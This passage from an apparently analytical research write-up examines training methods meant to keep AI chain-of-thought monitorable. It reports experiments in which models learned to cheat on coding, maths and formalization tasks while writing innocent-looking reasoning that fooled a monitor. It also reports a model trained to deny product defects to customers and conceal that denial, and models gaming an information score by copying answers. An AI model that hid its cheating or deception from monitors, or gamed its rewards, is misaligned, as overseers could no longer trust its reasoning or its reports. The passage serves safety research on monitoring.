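| Mathematics, task and monitor | −0.23 | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 96.9% |
| Mathematics, task, monitor and information | 0.10 | 1.3% | 19.0% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Mathematics, true | −0.02 | 2.6% | 23.6% | 90.2% | 97.4% |
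| Formalization, task only | 0.027 | 85.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% | 85.1% |
| Formalization, task and monitor | 0.033 | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 98.4% |
| Formalization, task, monitor and information | 0.085 | 25.8% | 23.3% | 51.2% | 74.3% |
| Formalization, true | 0.027 | 7.2% | 34.1% | 78.7% | 92.8% |

Adding the information reward greatly reduced cheating on all three tasks, although correct solutions remained less common than under the true reward. Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, behaved similarly on formalization. It cheated 97.6% of the time under the task and monitor rewards, and adding the information reward cut this to 18.4%.

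In mathematics and formalization, the models learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then cheat, even when the reward ignored the monitor. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* also finds that rationales can become less revealing when training penalizes only the outputs. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Such reasoning can also earn reward indirectly, because it makes safe-looking outputs more likely.

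Another language model rated the rationales from 0 to 4 for *coverage*, meaning how much of the reasoning behind the output they contain. Adding the information reward to the task and monitor rewards raised coverage from 1.67 to 2.60 in code and from 0.97 to 2.47 in formalization, but only from 3.27 to 3.33 in mathematics. Such ratings can be misleading, because the model that scored 3.27 cheated 97% of the time and almost always fooled the monitor.

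### Did the monitor get better?

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the information reward keeps the monitor accurate, but the last two columns of the table suggest that the monitor's accuracy mostly reflects how often the models cheated. In the runs that rewarded the model for fooling the monitor, the monitor called nearly every rollout honest, so its accuracy was close to the share of honest rollouts. Once the information reward had made cheating rare, calling every rollout honest would have been right 88.1% of the time in code, and the monitor was right 88.9% of the time. In mathematics and formalization, the monitor did worse than calling every rollout honest, by 4 and 23 percentage points. The theory behind the reward concerns uplift, the accuracy a monitor gains from the rationale, and this monitor gained almost none. A better monitor might have gained more, since this one is weak and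 raises many false alarms.

The researchers also compared the score with the monitor's accuracy during training. They smoothed both curves, averaged them over the runs and calculated their rank correlation, which is 1 when they always rise and fall together. Under the task and monitor rewards, the correlation was 0.93 in code and 0.87 in mathematics. With the information reward, it fell to 0.35 and 0.04. In formalization, it was 0.33 under the task reward alone, −0.10 with the monitor reward added and −0.42 with the information reward added as well.

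They interpret the high values as a sign that the score and the monitor's accuracy fall together when a model learns to fool the monitor. The low values would then mean that the information reward has stopped this from happening, so that rationales stay informative under pressure. This may be right, but the correlations are weak evidence. Any two curves that decline throughout training have a high rank correlation, even if they are unrelated. Correlations within shorter stretches of training are less affected by this, and under the monitor reward they averaged 0.84 in code but only 0.48 in mathematics. The low values are also ambiguous, because if accuracy stays high throughout, most of its remaining variation is noise, which would not correlate with the score.

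A developer who rewards the score can no longer use it to track monitorability. In formalization, two models both scored 0.027 bits per token, but the monitor was right about one 16% of the time and about the other 79% of the time. The model trained on the score reached 0.085, and the monitor was right about it 51% of the time.

A low score doesn't show that monitoring will fail, either. The model trained on the task reward alone had the lowest score in code, 0.003, yet the monitor must have caught at least 92% of its cheating to reach the accuracy in the table. The monitor was instructed to treat a rationale without a detailed general solution as cheating. This model's rationales had an average coverage of only 0.81, so the monitor may simply have been reacting to how little they contained. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) links gains in monitorability during ordinary reinforcement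 learning to a fall in the entropy of the model's responses. If the entropy of the outputs also falls, the ceiling on I(O;Z|X) falls with it, and the score could drop while monitorability improves.

Raising the cap on the information reward made the models' outputs worse. On coding tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model began to write very simple rationales, which the monitor rated as suspicious, and outputs that often weren't even attempts at cheating. The 7-billion-parameter model solved fewer problems as the cap rose. Anwar and colleagues say that the cap and the multiplier need careful tuning. Computing the reward doesn't require labels, but tuning it by checking for cheating and correct solutions does require them.

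### Telling the model how it is graded

A model could also raise its score by repeating its answer in the rationale. In the earlier experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, the share of rationales that did so rose from 3.8% to 55.1% under a prompt that described the grading, and to 26.0% under one that described it in full detail. Without the information reward, only 2.0% of rationales repeated the answer under the detailed prompt, so the copying came from the combination of the reward and the prompt.

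A judge model labelled only about 1% of rollouts as deliberate gaming under either of these prompts. This result offers limited reassurance because the judge looked for signs that the model intended to exploit the grading. It would miss a model that had merely learned to repeat its answer because that was rewarded, or one that left its motive out of the rationale. The rise in copying measures the effect of training more directly. Coverage also fell from 3.81 to 3.52 under the prompt that produced the most copying, but not under the other.

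Anwar and colleagues argue that copying is a poor way to raise the score, because it works only if the rollouts in a group reach different answers. If eight of 16 rollouts answer B and eight answer C, perfect copying gives each rollout a score of 1 bit. To raise its score by copying, the model would have to vary its answers, and some of them would then be wrong. The researchers found no sign that it did this. A measure of similarity between rollouts hardly changed, at 0.781 with the ordinary prompt and 0.763 and 0.769 with the others.

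The argument holds for short answers but not for long outputs. Sixteen programs for the same task will usually differ in their details, so a model that drafts its program in the rationale can score close to the full 4 bits without losing accuracy. Formalization, which has long outputs, is the only one of the three tasks where the information reward made copying more common. Deleting the copied text there barely changed the monitor's accuracy, so any increase in the score from copying did not help the monitor.

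### Training on the least informative rationales

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the follow-up from October 2026, Anwar and colleagues use the score in a separate stage after other training, where the model gets no reward for its task or for its effect on a monitor. They make two changes to guard against the problems above.

The average score can rise because already informative rationales become more informative while the worst stay the same. The researchers therefore cap the scores in each group at the 75th percentile. The top quarter of rationales all earn the same reward, so the model gains only by improving the others. In every test, this produced higher-rated rationales than training on the average score, both on average and for the worst rationale per question.

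They also limit how far training can change what a given rationale leads to. If p is the output distribution after a rationale and p_ref is the starting model's distribution after the same rationale, the limit applies to the average of the chi-squared divergence

χ² = Σ [p(o|x,z) − p_ref(o|x,z)]² / p_ref(o|x,z)

Suppose a rationale leads to an honest program 80% of the time and a cheating one 20% of the time. If training shifts this to 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.06. If training shifts it to 20% and 80%, the divergence is 2.25, far above the limit of 0.4 that the researchers use for code. To invent a private encoding, a model would have to give old text a new meaning, which the limit discourages. The model can still change which rationales it writes. To keep the two pressures separate, the score adjusts only how the model writes rationale tokens, and the limit adjusts only how it writes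 output tokens.

There is some theory behind such limits. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a model can improve on an unknown true goal by optimizing an imperfect stand-in under a chi-squared penalty. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the guaranteed improvement shrinks as the stand-in's correlation with the true goal weakens and as the model moves further from its starting point. These proofs don't cover Anwar and colleagues' method, because they assume a penalty on changes in the model's behaviour as a whole, while the method limits only what follows a given rationale. The guarantee would also require a known correlation between the score and monitorability across the starting model's rollouts.

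In the coding test, the researchers started with a model that had learned to cheat and to hide its cheating from a monitor. They then checked the retrained models on problems held out from training.

| Model | Cheating | Correct | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information training without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
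| Information training with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

These figures are more informative than overall accuracy, because the share of cheating that a monitor catches doesn't automatically rise when cheating becomes rarer. Training without the limit produced the least cheating, but most of the model's programs were simply wrong, and the monitor flagged a fifth of the rollouts without cheating. With the limit, false alarms stayed almost as rare as before. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

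### Revealing a strategy and replacing it

A model that hides its cheating can become easier to monitor in two ways. Anwar and colleagues call it *revelation* when the model still cheats but now discloses the cheating in its rationale. They call it *replacement* when the model switches to different reasoning that leads to different behaviour, such as an honest plan followed by an honest program.

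| | Honest program | Cheating program |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale describes an honest solution | Result of replacement | Starting point |
| Rationale describes cheating | Mismatch | Result of revelation |

If half the rollouts pair an honest plan with an honest program and the other half pair an open plan to cheat with a cheating program, the rationale carries 1 bit about whether the program cheats. If rollouts are spread evenly over all four combinations of plan and program, it carries none. An even split between the other two combinations, where the stated plan is always the opposite of what the model does, would also give 1 bit, because mutual information doesn't depend on what the rationale means. The score doesn't favour revelation over replacement. Which one occurs depends on what the starting model already does at least occasionally. In the code experiment, earlier training had penalized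 the model for admitting to cheating, so the researchers suspect that honest solutions were easier for it to reach than open cheating.

An exchange of rationales supports this. The researchers gave each model's rationales to the other and let it write the program.

| Source of the rationale | Starting model writes the program | Retrained model writes the program |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.0% correct | 10.8% correct |
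| Retrained model | 47.6% correct | 48.2% correct |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the rationale, whichever model reads it. The retrained model has therefore learned to write different rationales, but it still responds to a given rationale much as before. Because the researchers set the rationale themselves, this result is stronger evidence that the text influences the program than any rise in the score would be.

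Most of the benefit in code came from replacement. Out of 1,000 programs, the starting model would produce about 851 cases of cheating that the monitor missed, and the retrained model about 167. If the model had cheated less but the monitor had caught the same small share as before, it would still have missed about 262 cases. Less cheating accounts for roughly 86% of the improvement, and better detection for the rest. Replacement is welcome in a model that developers want to release, but a retrained model that behaves differently reveals little about what the original was hiding.

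In another experiment, more of the improvement came from the model revealing its deception. Documents written for the purpose had taught GPT-OSS-120B to deny known product defects to customers and to conceal this in its reasoning. After training with the score and the limit, it denied defects in 24.5% of relevant rollouts, down from 55.6%, and a monitor caught 93.1% of the denials, up from 39.5%. In scenarios where the model sometimes denied a defect both before and after the training, the share caught rose from 38.6% to 92.6%, so the higher catch rate was not only due to denials ending in the scenarios where they were hardest to catch. Training without the limit stopped the denials altogether, so the limit seems to have preserved some of the deception here.

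The researchers also trained models that nobody had deliberately damaged. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse, the share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 21.9% to 22.8%. But two monitors became better at predicting from partial rationales whether a response would be unsafe. Their balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight, rose from 61.3% to 66.1% for one and from 64.5% to 69.8% for the other. Since behaviour hardly changed, replacement is unlikely to explain this gain.

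### Better rationales or longer ones

Developers often train models to reason more briefly, which saves computation but can remove steps that a monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B for brevity for 200 steps, then tried to repair the damage by training it to raise the information score. A judge model rated each rationale for coverage and legibility, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the two ratings. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, this mean fell from 3.79 to 3.48 in the first stage and rose to 3.66 in the second. The model recovered 56.3% of the loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42.4% of the loss on the knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro and 23.6% on the mathematics competition AIME.

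The repaired rationales were also longer, and Guan and colleagues find that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. The researchers kept a copy of the model from halfway through the compression, which is a useful comparison because its rationales are about as long as the repaired ones. The table gives the median number of tokens and the average rating.

| Questions | After 200 steps of compression | After 200 steps and the repair | After 100 steps of compression |
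|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 261 tokens, 3.48 | 384 tokens, 3.66 | 367 tokens, 3.62 |
| MMLU-Pro | 89 tokens, 3.87 | 119 tokens, 3.91 | 115 tokens, 3.91 |
| AIME | 1,255 tokens, 3.63 | 1,637 tokens, 3.69 | 1,583 tokens, 3.73 |

Stopping the compression early gave almost the same ratings as the repair, at almost the same length. The repair did slightly better on GPQA Diamond, the same on MMLU-Pro and slightly worse on AIME. Most of the recovery may therefore come from writing more. The ratings are also a weak test. The mathematics model that nearly always fooled its monitor scored 3.27 for coverage and 3.95 for legibility, which combine to about 3.6 on the same scale, although a different judge rated it on different questions.

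The researchers tested whether rationales influenced the answer without relying on anyone's opinion of the text. They cut rationales off at successive points, sampled new continuations from each point and looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, the share of rationales with at least one such passage rose from 37.4% after compression to 41.9% after the repair. Longer rationales have more chances to contain one, but the share of tested passages that had this effect also rose, from 26.4% to 30.7%. Both gains are small compared with the uncertainty from testing only 198 questions.
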